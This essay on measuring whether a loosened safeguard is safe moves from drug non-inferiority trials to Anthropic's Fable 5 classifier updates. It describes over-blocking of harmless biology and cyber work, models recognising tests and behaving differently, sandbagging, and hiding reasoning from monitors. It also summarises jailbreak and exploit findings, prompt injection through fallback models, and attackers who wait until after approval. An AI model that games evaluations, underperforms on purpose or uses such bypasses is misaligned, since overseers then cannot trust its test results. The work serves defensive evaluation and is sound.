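Stempel's team at GlaxoSmithKline expected 0.75% of patients to have a serious event, so they needed 11,664 patients to get 87 cases. There were actually 34 cases among patients taking the combination and 33 among those taking the steroid alone. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of events in the two groups, was 1.03, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.64 to 1.66. The trial passed because the interval's upper limit was below 2.

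The other trials passed too. The FDA (2017) combined the three trials in adults and adolescents and found serious events in 116 of 17,537 patients taking the combination and 105 of 17,552 taking the steroid alone. The hazard ratio was 1.10 (0.85 to 1.44). In December 2017 the FDA removed the boxed warning from the combination inhalers but kept it on products containing only a LABA. The agency acknowledged that it had not designed the trials to rule out any increase at all.

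A doubling is a generous margin, because at the expected event rate it would have allowed nearly 75 more patients in every 10,000 to have a serious event within six months. The combined data ruled out an increase of more than about 26 in 10,000. Busse (2018), in an independent analysis for the committee overseeing the trials, found that 9.8% of patients on the combination had an asthma attack that needed treatment, compared with 11.7% on the steroid alone, or about 184 fewer patients in 10,000. Most of these attacks were less serious than one requiring a hospital stay, but the benefit was large enough to make a good case for removing the warning.

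The evidence for children was weaker. In a trial of 6,208 children aged 4 to 11, the FDA accepted a margin of 2.7. Serious events occurred in 27 children taking the combination and 21 taking the steroid alone, for a hazard ratio of 1.29 (0.73 to 2.27). The upper limit corresponds to about 86 extra serious events per 10,000 children. It was also less clear that the combination reduced attacks in this group, because the confidence interval included no effect. A separate decision for children would have been harder to justify on these data alone.

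### Deaths among the hospital stays

The boxed warning was about deaths, but the trials mostly counted hospital stays. Before the results came in, Suissa and Ariel (2013) warned in *US Food and Drug Administration-mandated trials* that this could hide a rise in deaths. Even seven deaths on the combination and one on the steroid alone, they noted, would leave the difference statistically uncertain. If the drugs were equally dangerous, a split at least that uneven among eight deaths would occur about 7% of the time.

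Busse counted even fewer deaths, two among 36,010 patients, both in the combination group. If LABAs made no difference, two deaths would fall in the same group half the time. Two deaths among that group's 18,004 patients give an upper bound of about 3.5 per 10,000 over six months. That rules out the 6 per 10,000 that researchers expected from earlier analyses, but not a smaller increase. Busse concluded that prospective studies are unlikely to give a precise estimate of the risk of death or intubation.

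Sears (2009), in *Safety of Long-Acting Beta-Agonists*, had argued against running another trial. Earlier data on patients taking both drugs suggested that LABAs might add 0.25 serious outcomes per 1,000 people, and Sears called a study able to settle such a small difference "logistically and scientifically impossible". A trial with that difference as its margin and the event rate that Stempel's team expected would need about 1.5 million patients in each group, according to the formula for two groups. The FDA made its trials feasible by accepting a margin about 30 times wider.

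Suissa and Ariel also pointed out that many volunteers already used a LABA, and those assigned to the steroid-only group would have to stop. Stopping could make that group temporarily worse and lead researchers to underestimate the relative risk by about 20%. In Stempel's trial, nearly two-thirds of patients had been using a LABA. Correcting for a 20% bias would raise that trial's upper limit from 1.66 to about 2.1, which would fail. The combined upper limit would rise from 1.44 to 1.8, which would still pass. The conclusion for adults therefore holds despite this objection, but only because several trials were combined.

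However, requiring several separate trials makes a harmless drug more likely to fail at least one by chance. If it has a 90% chance of passing each of five trials, it has a 41% chance of failing at least one. Suissa and Ariel urged the FDA to decide in advance how it would interpret mixed results. An AI developer that tests a relaxation separately in five countries should do the same.

All these results leave out the patients in most danger, because the trials excluded anyone with a history of life-threatening asthma.

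### Varenicline and the choice of outcome

Varenicline helps people stop smoking. After reports of serious changes in patients' mood and behaviour, the FDA added a boxed warning in 2009 and required a trial, later known as EAGLES. The trial enrolled 8,144 smokers, about half of them with a psychiatric diagnosis, and compared varenicline with bupropion (another stop-smoking drug), nicotine patches and a placebo (FDA, 2016).

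| | Varenicline | Bupropion | Nicotine patch | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant psychiatric events, no diagnosis | 3.1% | 3.5% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Significant psychiatric events, with diagnosis | 12.2% | 11.8% | 9.8% | 9.5% |
| Not smoking from week 9 to week 24, with diagnosis | 18% | 14% | 13% | 8% |

The FDA's announcement gives no non-inferiority margin, but the rates allow a rough estimate of what the trial could rule out. Each group of patients with a diagnosis had about 1,000 people, so the 95% confidence interval for varenicline's extra risk runs from about 0 to 5.4 percentage points, and the trial could rule out only increases larger than that. It therefore did not show that varenicline was safe for these patients, and the FDA said the risk was still present.

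The FDA nevertheless removed varenicline's boxed warning and REMS, while keeping an ordinary warning on the label. The best estimate is that for every 1,000 smokers with a psychiatric diagnosis, the drug would help about 100 more to quit through week 24 and cause a psychiatric event, usually not a serious one, in about 27 more. The decision was reasonable on those figures.

The choice of outcome is open to more criticism. *Medication-assisted quit rates in participants with smoking-related diseases in EAGLES* describes a new measure that combined 16 kinds of psychiatric event, covering 261 medical terms. A small rise in suicides could easily go unnoticed among so many other events. Even if none of the roughly 1,000 varenicline patients with a diagnosis had died by suicide, the rule of three would exclude only rates above 3 in 1,000.

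The main measure in EAGLES also left out mild events, and it showed no significant increase in psychiatric problems with bupropion. The Cochrane review *Antidepressants for smoking cessation* counted events of any severity and concluded that bupropion increases psychiatric problems, even though over 95% of its data on these events came from EAGLES. The difference in severity threshold may explain the different conclusions. A developer could likewise reach different conclusions about a chatbot depending on whether it counted every distressing conversation or only those that led to an emergency.

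Other researchers thought the FDA had been too cautious. Shortly before the removal, Davies and Thomas (2016) argued in *The Food and Drug Administration and varenicline* that the boxed warning did not accurately reflect the evidence and that people would take it to mean varenicline caused the events. The warning may also have done harm by putting smokers off an effective treatment.

### Rosiglitazone and the heart attacks

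Rosiglitazone lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. In 2007, Nissen and Wolski combined 42 trials and found that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher with the drug. As *Thiazolidinediones* recounts, an FDA advisory panel voted 20 to 3 that July that the evidence pointed to an increased risk. The FDA added a boxed warning in 2007 and imposed tight restrictions in 2010.

The combined data were sparse. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* describes a later set of 54 rosiglitazone trials, of which 15 had no major heart problem or stroke in any group and another 21 had them in only one group. In about two-thirds of the trials, a larger share of patients dropped out of the comparison group than the rosiglitazone group. If researchers stopped tracking patients who dropped out, they would have counted fewer of the comparison group's heart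 attacks, which would make rosiglitazone look worse.

A larger trial, RECORD, was already under way; European regulators had asked for it in 2000. It assigned 4,447 patients either to rosiglitazone plus one standard drug or to two standard drugs. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* reports that, after an average of 5.5 years, the hazard ratio for a hospital stay or death from cardiovascular causes was 0.99 (0.85 to 1.16). The upper limit was below the trial's margin of 1.2, so RECORD passed a much stricter test than the one set for the LABA trials.

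But the restrictions were mainly a response to heart attacks. For those the hazard ratio was 1.14, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.63, which includes both no effect and the 43% increase that had caused the alarm. RECORD made a large overall increase in cardiovascular harm unlikely, but it did not settle whether the drug raised the risk of heart attack.

*PPARγ and Its Role in Cardiovascular Diseases* lists further weaknesses in RECORD, including few events, low statistical power and incomplete follow-up. Having few events makes a non-inferiority trial harder to pass, so low power alone is not a good reason to doubt that RECORD passed. Incomplete follow-up is more worrying, since the patients lost to follow-up may be the ones who fell ill. More patients in the rosiglitazone group also took statins, which prevent heart attacks and could have masked some of the harm. Heart failure was more common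 with rosiglitazone, so that risk remained whatever the drug's effect on heart attacks.

Doctors and patients in RECORD knew who was taking which drug, and this could have influenced how they reported events. At the FDA's request, the Duke Clinical Research Institute re-examined the data and confirmed the original findings, according to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*. Independent reviewers can correct a misclassified heart attack, but they can't recover one that nobody recorded or narrow the confidence interval by much.

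The FDA announced in November 2013 that it would lift most of the restrictions, and it ended the drug's REMS in December 2015. *Peroxisome proliferator-activated receptor agonists modulate neuropathic pain* welcomed the 2013 decision and partly blamed the conflicting safety data for the lack of research on using such drugs to treat nerve pain in people. A count of diabetes patients would not show this harm from prolonged uncertainty.

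### What a large AI service can measure

A company with 200 million chatbot users could put 1% of them, or 2 million people, in each group, which is far more than any of these drug trials had. A one-sided 5% test with 80% power could then rule out the following increases.

| Usual rate of harm | Expected cases per group | Smallest increase the study could rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 8% |
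| 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 25% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 79% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 | Roughly 250% |

(The formula is unreliable with as few as 2 cases.)

Large services can therefore measure fairly common harms well. These might include users losing money to a scam, or teenagers seeing sexual content after a developer loosens an age gate. Recruiting users would be easy, but finding out what happened to them would be hard, because a chatbot company usually sees nothing after the conversation ends. In the LABA trials, by contrast, a committee judged whether each hospital stay was due to asthma, without knowing which drug the patient had taken.

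Missed cases make a study less precise. If the company learns of only 5% of overdoses, the study that needed 495,000 users per group would need about 9.9 million. If the company learns of a larger share of overdoses in one group than in the other, the comparison is biased no matter how many users the study includes.

False cases can be worse because they can make a dangerous change look safe. Suppose the true rate of overdoses doubles from 1 to 2 in 10,000, but reviewers also wrongly record 10 harmless conversations in every 10,000 as overdoses. The measured rate rises from 11 to 12 in 10,000, an increase of 9%. If the margin allowed a 50% increase, the change would pass in a large enough study, although overdoses had doubled. Setting the margin as an absolute number of extra cases prevents this error, but the false cases still add noise, so the study needs about 11 times as many users as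 it would without them.

### Harms that must not happen even once

Counting cases cannot justify relaxing a safeguard against a catastrophe. In the earlier example, a relaxation worth $1 million a year was acceptable only if it would cause a $10 billion catastrophe less than once in 10,000 years. By the rule of three, showing this directly would take 30,000 years without a catastrophe.

Having more users doesn't help. A year without a catastrophe among 100 million users rules out a rate above 3 per 100 million users, but that still allows up to three catastrophes a year across the whole service. A non-inferiority study would be no better, because it needs cases to compare. The LABA design needed 87 cases to rule out even a doubling, and nobody could let a study run until there had been one catastrophe, let alone 87.

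A developer could instead count a more common event, such as the model answering a dangerous question. Like hospital stays in the asthma trials, these answers are frequent enough to measure but may be a poor guide to the harm that matters. One excellent answer may help an attacker more than a thousand vague ones, and nobody knows how many dangerous answers lead to one attack.

The case for relaxing the safeguard could instead rest on the limits of the model's abilities. If people with full access to the unrestricted model do no better at a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task than people with a search engine, the safeguard is probably preventing little. But these trials are small. If 30 novices use the model and all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on their success rate is still about 10%. The evidence is stronger if they also fail at much easier steps that the full task requires,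 because the model is then a long way from being dangerous. The developer has to repeat these tests for each new model, since it may be more capable than the last.

If the model could give an attacker real help, the developer has to show that the remaining defences would stop the attack. Testing each layer separately takes far fewer attempts than testing the whole system, but combining the results this way assumes that the layers fail independently. Three hundred failed attacks on a layer put the upper bound on its failure rate at about 1%. If three layers each fail 1% of the time, independently, only one attack in a million gets past all of them. Testing the layers to this level takes 900 attempts, while testing the whole system to the same level would take 3 million. But one jailbreak might defeat all three layers at once, and the one-in-a-million estimate would then be far too low.

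Testing the layers together avoids that assumption but proves less. If 3,000 attacks on the whole system all fail, the upper bound on the success rate is one in 1,000, and it applies only to attacks like those the testers tried. With ten serious attempts a year, that bound allows one success a century, which is 100 times the break-even rate. The developer would also need evidence that an attacker who got through would have less than a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe with the model's help.

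## Testing a loosened safeguard for false alarms, misses and attack

Test results apply only to the version tested, so a developer that loosens a classifier has to test it again before release. The developer needs to know how many harmless requests the new version blocks, how many harmful ones it misses and how hard it is for an attacker to defeat.

False alarms, misses and resistance to attack each need their own test. To count false alarms, reviewers can read a random sample of blocked requests, most of which will be harmless. Random traffic is much less useful for counting misses, because if 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, a reviewer has to read about 1,000 to find one. The developer instead needs a set of requests that experts have labelled as harmful, and should run the old and new classifiers on it. To measure resistance to attack, the developer can pay skilled people to try to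 defeat the whole system (red-teaming) and record how long they take and what they get.

A classifier that misses few requests in a fixed, prepared set may still be vulnerable to attack, because an attacker who is blocked rewords the request and tries again.

### What a fall in blocks can hide

Developers often announce a relaxed safeguard by reporting how much less it blocks. In the earlier biology example, the strict setting blocked 10,088 of 100,000 requests, and 98 of those were harmful. Suppose a new version blocks 85% fewer requests, for a total of 1,513. Two classifiers could both block that many requests but catch very different numbers of harmful ones.

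| New version | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests blocked | Misses (of 100 harmful requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts requests better | 1,415 | 98 | 2 |
| Same skill, looser threshold | 1,453 | 60 | 40 |

The two versions differ by only 38 false alarms among 99,900 harmless requests, which users would hardly notice, but the second version misses 20 times as many harmful requests. Because nearly all blocks are false alarms, counting blocks gives a good estimate of false alarms but hardly helps in estimating misses.

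A test with 100 harmful requests would easily distinguish these two versions, but smaller differences require many more requests. The earlier non-inferiority formula gives about 2,400 harmful requests per version to show that a 2% miss rate has not risen to 3%, although running both versions on the same requests can reduce that number.

Narrowing the rule makes the miss rate ambiguous. Suppose the developer decides that 30 of the 100 harmful requests are now acceptable, and the new classifier allows those 30 and misses 2 of the other 70. The miss rate is about 3% under the new rule and 32% under the old one. A developer should report both, because the lower figure measures how well the classifier follows the new rule and the higher one measures how much more help people can now get.

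### Fable 5 at launch

Between June and September 2026, Anthropic tightened Claude Fable's safeguards once and loosened them twice. These are the main results from its announcements and system cards (the test reports it publishes with new models).

| Date | False alarms | Misses | Resistance to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9: launch | Safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions | No harmful single-message cyber requests answered in one outside test | Automated attacker completed 5% of simple cyber tasks |
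| June 30: stricter cyber classifier | More during routine coding, but no figure | No overall figure | One reported technique blocked in over 99% of cases |
| August 7: narrower biology rules | Biology fallbacks down about 85% | No figure | No figure |
| September 1: new cyber rules in Fable 5.1 | Cyber interventions down about 60% per Claude Code session | Top score on Anthropic's own set of harmful cyber requests | No critical jailbreak found for cyber |

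At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic later explained that refining the classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi defended this choice by arguing that users' realistic alternative was to use Opus all the time, rather than being sent back to an Opus model 5% of the time. This is a good defence of the launch, since a blocked user was no worse off than before Fable 5 existed, but it doesn't help decide how far to loosen the safeguard afterwards.

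In its system card for Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) reported that an automated attacker targeting the cyber safeguards completed 5% of a set of cyber tasks, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7. Anthropic did not consider the 5% a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

Human testers mostly attacked a version of Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, rather than Fable 5 itself. The testing firm 10a Labs spent about 20 hours and failed. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, got the model to exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox browser after spending five days adapting an approach it had developed against an earlier version of the safeguards. The time taken is more informative than a pass or a fail because it roughly indicates how much effort an attack requires. It also suggests that updating a safeguard may only delay a skilled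 attacker.

The evidence on false alarms was less clear. In the same system card, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, or 0.49% with the standing instructions used in Anthropic's own app. Yet almost everyone who asked it about biology was getting a weaker model. The test probably didn't capture this because it counted refusals, and a request that falls back to Opus still gets an answer. A developer that uses fallbacks should also count those triggered by harmless requests as false alarms, although each one does less harm than a refusal.

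In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, the outside tester seconds0 put harmless academic questions to Fable 5 and, for comparison, to Opus 4.8, and warned that Anthropic could retune the classifier at any time without changing the model. Security researchers complained that simple tasks such as analysing code set off the filters, according to *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on a French developers' site. Users and testers could not easily have found false alarms from the hidden safeguard against AI development that Fable 5 had at launch. Willison (2026) believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced such silent interventions.

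### The reported bypass and the stricter classifier

The export controls of June 12 followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, the government feared that hostile actors could get past the model's guardrails.

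Anthropic built a stricter classifier before the government lifted the controls. The company said the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the responses it missed were not detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic did not say how many attempts it had tested or how the classifier performed against variations of the technique.

A safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts also offers less protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 69 attempts give an even chance of at least one success. Account monitoring might well detect dozens of blocked attempts before one succeeds, which is a good reason to test blocking and monitoring together.

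The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", and Poireault (2026) attributed the same description to the company in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Government tests are valuable because the government isn't selling the model. But without a success rate, a number of hours or a list of tasks, others can't use CAISI's verdict as a baseline for judging a later relaxation.

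According to Anthropic, its safety margin also helps against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks are narrow and move a user only slightly past the classifier's boundary, so they gain an attacker little if the requests just beyond it are mostly harmless. The company thought that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then were minor ones of this kind. A narrow harmful jailbreak reaches a specific dangerous behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of them.

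Suppose a developer narrows the margin so that the classifier allows the harmless requests in it but still blocks every dangerous request in the test set. False alarms fall and the miss rate stays the same, but a jailbreak that used to reach only harmless material may now reach something dangerous. Only a new round of attacks would reveal this, so a developer that narrows the margin should repeat the red-teaming even if the miss rate hasn't changed.

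### The August biology update

The biology safeguards had frustrated many users before Anthropic narrowed them in August. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) includes users' accounts of sessions that stopped partway through a task, and reports that over-blocking had become a running joke.

Anthropic gave a figure for the fall in biology fallbacks but not for misses. It said only that it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. That description would fit a miss rate of 1% and might also fit one of 10%. The announcement doesn't give the size of the test set, compare the old and new classifiers on harmful requests or mention any new attempt to defeat the classifier.

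This is a serious gap because Anthropic's warnings were strongest in biology. Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help that they "could not find anywhere else". Readers can't use the published evidence to distinguish between the two classifiers in the table of invented numbers above. The change may well have been safe, since explaining a lab result is very different from designing a pathogen, and professional research questions still went to a weaker model.

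The company should keep its test questions private, because a list of dangerous biology questions could itself be dangerous. Publishing a single miss rate is much less sensitive, since it doesn't identify which requests get through. Anthropic published a comparable result for cybersecurity less than four weeks later.

Even the 85% figure is hard to interpret, because it has been used for different measurements. In August, the figure referred to the fall in all biology fallbacks. In September, Anthropic used it for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* then reported it as 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions. These measurements would give different percentages if harmful or professional requests made up much of the total.

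The fallback model had changed too. At launch, biology requests that Fable 5 blocked went to Opus 4.8, since the system card said they would go to the latest Opus model. By August they went to Opus 5. A more capable fallback gives better answers to both harmless and harmful requests, so it loosens the safeguard even if the classifier stays the same. Developers should test how much dangerous help each new fallback model can give.

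### The September cyber update

Fable 5.1 came out on September 1 with better evidence on misses, at least for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the classifiers "fully saturate" a test of recall, the share of harmful examples they flag, which means they missed none, or almost none, on that test.

The description of the test doesn't say how many examples it contained. By the rule of three, even catching all of 1,000 independent examples would be consistent with a miss rate of up to 0.3%. That bound would apply only to requests like the ones in the test. A saturated test is also poor at detecting a decline, because the old and new versions can both score 100% even if one is considerably weaker. Anthropic would need harder examples to detect the difference.

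The safeguard's two-stage design creates another possible blind spot. A probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. It passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a separate classifier, which helps decide whether to block it. A harmful request that the probe misses never reaches the classifier. If the probe catches 98% of harmful requests and the classifier catches 99% of those, the system catches about 97%.

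For a separate test of vulnerability finding, Anthropic used its monitoring probes to select real traffic and another AI model to grade it. Real traffic is more realistic than invented examples, but if the monitoring probes miss the same requests as the blocking probe, the test leaves those requests out and the results look too good. Anthropic could check for this by having people read a random sample of the traffic that no probe flagged.

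The new permission to search for vulnerabilities was only one reason cyber interventions fell by about 60%. The permission covers source code but not compiled programs, which attackers search more often. Anthropic also updated the classifiers to be more precise, but because the model was more capable, it chose a wider safety margin, which would tend to increase blocks. The 60% figure doesn't show how much each change contributed. Separate tests of defensive coding showed a large fall in false alarms, so better sorting of harmless from harmful requests was probably part of the improvement.

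Fable 5.1 kept the existing biology safeguards even though the underlying model had become more capable at biology. Even if the miss rate stayed the same, each miss could now give an attacker more help. The system card has a section on how much harmful cyber activity the classifiers catch, but its table of contents lists no matching section for biology.

Anthropic loosened the safeguards again in November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests and 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that the company described the safeguards as equally robust. If the successive percentages are comparable, blocks have fallen since launch by about 91% in biology and 84% in cybersecurity. Small increases in the miss rate can also add up. If each new version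 is allowed to miss one percentage point more than the last, five versions can add five points, even though each passes its own test.

### Testing the whole system

Users get the combined output of a model, a classifier and a fallback, so a developer has to test all three together. The commentator paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, pointed to results from prompt injection tests in the September system card that show why. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else.

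In one test, the safeguards sent 64% of requests to a weaker fallback model, and every successful attack came from a fallback response. None of the 2,826 responses from Fable 5.1 itself resulted from a successful attack. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.1% for its failure rate, but only on the requests that the classifier let it answer, which excluded those that looked most dangerous.

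The classifier was therefore reducing the risk of misuse by the person asking while increasing the risk of attacks on that person's agent. As paddo acknowledges, heavy use of the fallback was intended here, because the tests consisted of hostile cyber tasks. But loosening a safeguard can make a system safer in some respects, so a developer should measure the safeguard's incremental effect on both the harms it reduces and those it increases.

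The September results also give a rough estimate of how much false alarms reduce performance. Fable 5.1 and the less restricted Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On a set of 66 demanding technical tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributed the gap to its earlier, less precise cyber safeguards. None of the subjects that paddo lists for these tasks is cybersecurity, so the safeguards appear to have lowered Fable 5.1's score with no security benefit. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so if the errors are independent, the loss could be anywhere from about zero to nearly 11 points.

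### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Testers will usually find some way past a safeguard, and a minor weakness shouldn't carry the same weight as a disastrous one. After the June export controls, Anthropic and its partners proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score combines four measurements:

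- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can learn the technique.

Assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level. They can raise it, for example if the developer has no quick fix, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is only informational.

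The one-way adjustment is a sensible protection against a company playing down a finding. Adding the scores is less convincing. If all four run from 0 to 4, a well-known, easy trick that gives little useful help could score 1, 1, 4 and 4, while a secret technique that lets experts attack almost anything could score 4, 4, 1 and 1. Both total 10, but the second could do far more damage if it leaked. Assessors could raise its level, but the result would then depend on their judgement rather than the formula.

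Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposed jailbreak score with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. That system gave people a common language, but its base score leaves out whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and what the affected computer does. The article cites research finding that choosing which flaws to fix by severity alone was no better than choosing at random. Anthropic's four measurements also leave out what the affected system does, though the same jailbreak matters much more in an agent that controls important infrastructure than in a customer-service chatbot.

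The scale is most useful for setting a limit in advance. A developer could commit to delaying the relaxation if testers find any jailbreak at level 3 or above within a stated number of hours. A result is less informative if it leaves out the lower levels and the number of hours. Anthropic reported in September that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This could be true even if testers had found several jailbreaks at level 3.

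### When a capability is available elsewhere

Capability gain is central to the scale because blocking help in Fable 5 would seem to prevent nothing if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic also made this argument about the Amazon report. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of an exploit.

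A safeguard's incremental effect depends on the baseline, which is what attackers could do without the model. If a blocked attacker switches to an equally good model, the safeguard prevents no harm and still burdens everyone else. In cybersecurity it could even do harm, because defenders lose help in finding flaws while attackers do not. Anthropic's framework uses Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used software, to show how the baseline changes over time. A jailbroken model that found the flaw in December 2021, before any tool could, would have helped attackers a great deal. The same output today would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw.

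But "available elsewhere" has to mean that the alternative is equally good, and a single matching result doesn't show that. A weaker model might succeed once in 50 attempts where a stronger one succeeds almost every time, or it might need an expert to pick out the useful answers. The developer should therefore compare success rates, cost and the skill required.

Anthropic's September tests come closer to such a comparison. They measured how well three of its models could find and exploit vulnerabilities, with the safeguards off for Mythos 5.1.

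| | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a vulnerability in open-source software | 78.7% | 80.0% | 79.4% |
| Built a full exploit in the Firefox test | 98.0% | 88.4% | 52.4% |

The models were about equally good at finding vulnerabilities, but the strongest was nearly twice as likely as Opus 5 to build a full exploit in Firefox. This supports Anthropic's decision to allow people to search source code for vulnerabilities but not to generate exploits. The evidence is incomplete, because all three models are Anthropic's own and the success rates give little information about which vulnerabilities each model found. One model might find rarer and more dangerous flaws than another with the same overall success rate.

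A comparison with alternatives should include only help that attackers can actually get, such as from a model without effective safeguards or one whose weights anyone can download and modify. Suppose two companies each have a model with the same dangerous ability and a good safeguard. If each treats the other's model as proof that the ability is available elsewhere, both could drop their safeguards, and attackers would gain an ability that neither model had given them before.

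Steps that are each available elsewhere may also be more dangerous together. An attacker might be able to find every step of a task in different places but lack the skill to combine them. If one model does the whole task, testing each step separately will understate how much the model helps the attacker.

The argument is therefore sound when equivalent help is easy to get elsewhere, and the case for a safeguard can weaken as other tools improve. But the argument can't justify Anthropic loosening the biology safeguards beyond basic questions, because the company believes Fable 5's advanced help isn't available elsewhere.

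### Attackers who adapt

Statistical bounds assume that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test. According to paddo, testers at Trajectory Labs made 6,500 requests over 74 hours, and Fable 5.1 on its own never gave them a working exploit. The testers did obtain four exploits in tests that did not rely on Fable 5.1 alone. If successes occur at a constant rate, 74 hours without one rules out rates above about one every 25 hours. A thousand equally skilled people spending ten hours each could still produce up to 400 successes.

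The true number could be lower, since most attackers are less skilled than professional testers. It could also be much higher, because attackers share what they find and the test could not cover techniques invented later.

Resilient Cyber describes a 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. A realistic test therefore measures how much time and skill an attack takes and how much damage it could do before the developer stops it.

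Some attackers may also deliberately wait. Someone who finds a weakness during public testing can keep it secret until the developer has approved the release. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proved that stricter testing cannot solve this problem on its own. If an attacker does nothing until the system passes and then acts freely, the test sees exactly what it would see with no attacker. The average number of extra failures is at least

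H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)

where H is the number of tasks that nobody inspects after approval, v is the failure rate under attack, p is the normal failure rate and γ is the largest acceptable chance that a system free of attack fails to win approval. Suppose failures rise from 1% to 21% under attack, the test approves at least 95% of such systems and 1,000 tasks follow. The attacker can then cause at least 190 extra failures on average. A larger test doesn't change any term in the formula.

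Singh also tried this on simulated banking agents, where attacks timed to follow approval caused about two extra security violations in every four tasks. Continued monitoring, with the power to withdraw approval, cut violations from 12 to about 4 in every 24 tasks, but the agents also completed less work. The proof assumes that the attacker knows when testing has ended and still has access. Both assumptions are realistic for a public chatbot, since companies announce their releases and anyone can open an account.

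### Models that recognise a test

If the model recognises that it is being tested, it may also refuse a request that it would have helped a real user with. In the June system card, Anthropic reported significant rates of this awareness in the model behind Fable 5 and said it was "not always verbalized", so reading the model's written reasoning will not reveal every case.

Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests when it recognises a test and 90% when it doesn't. If it recognises 80% of the test requests, evaluators will measure a refusal rate of 97.2%. They will expect it to comply with fewer than 3% of harmful requests from real users, when the true figure is 10%. Adding more test requests of the same kind reduces the random error in the estimate but doesn't correct this bias.

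A model's ability to recognise a test matters most when a relaxation replaces a classifier with the model's own refusals. A small classifier is less likely to recognise that it is being tested, although it can still learn quirks of the test examples that real requests don't share. Anthropic's September results suggest caution about relying on refusals. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to harmful single-message requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and it was more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't check.

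A model that recognizes a test of dangerous skills might also deliberately do badly on it, which would distort the evidence that a capability isn't dangerous. Researchers call this sandbagging. Anthropic found no instances of it when monitoring Mythos 5.1. But the company found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling what their written reasoning reveals, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

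A developer can reduce the problem by using real requests, with private details removed, so that the text gives fewer signs of being a test. It can then compare how often the model refuses these requests and those in the prepared set. A large gap would suggest that the prepared set is misleading. Anthropic used real traffic in September to measure false alarms on defensive coding. Measuring misses this way is harder because harmful requests are rare. Even a few dozen would reveal a difference as large as that between 97% and 90%, but the developer would have to find them without relying on the classifier it was testing.

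## Loosening a safeguard for some users only

When tests leave too much doubt to relax a safeguard for everyone, a developer can still relax it for users it can identify as low-risk. For example, a chatbot might discuss viruses with a vaccine researcher but not with the public, or write erotic fiction for adults but not for children.

The developer then needs evidence that the group is safe and that it can tell who belongs to it. The harm the change adds is roughly

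added harm = (A × a) + (M × m)

where A is the number of low-risk people who gain access, a is the average extra harm per low-risk person, M is the number of high-risk people who get in by mistake, and m is the average extra harm per high-risk person. Suppose 10 million low-risk users add one incident a year per million people, while 100,000 high-risk users add 100 per million. Each group then accounts for 10 incidents a year, although only 1% of the users are high-risk. A study of low-risk users alone would miss half the harm.

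### The plan for an adult mode in ChatGPT

OpenAI banned erotic uses of its models in 2021. Steven Adler, who led its product safety team at the time, explains why in DT Next's *Moral hazard*, a reprint of a New York Times essay. A customer's role-playing game kept producing sexual fantasies, some involving children. Adler writes that OpenAI was worried about users' intense attachment to chatbots, especially among people with mental health problems, rather than about erotica itself, and that it had no tools for managing such attachment safely.

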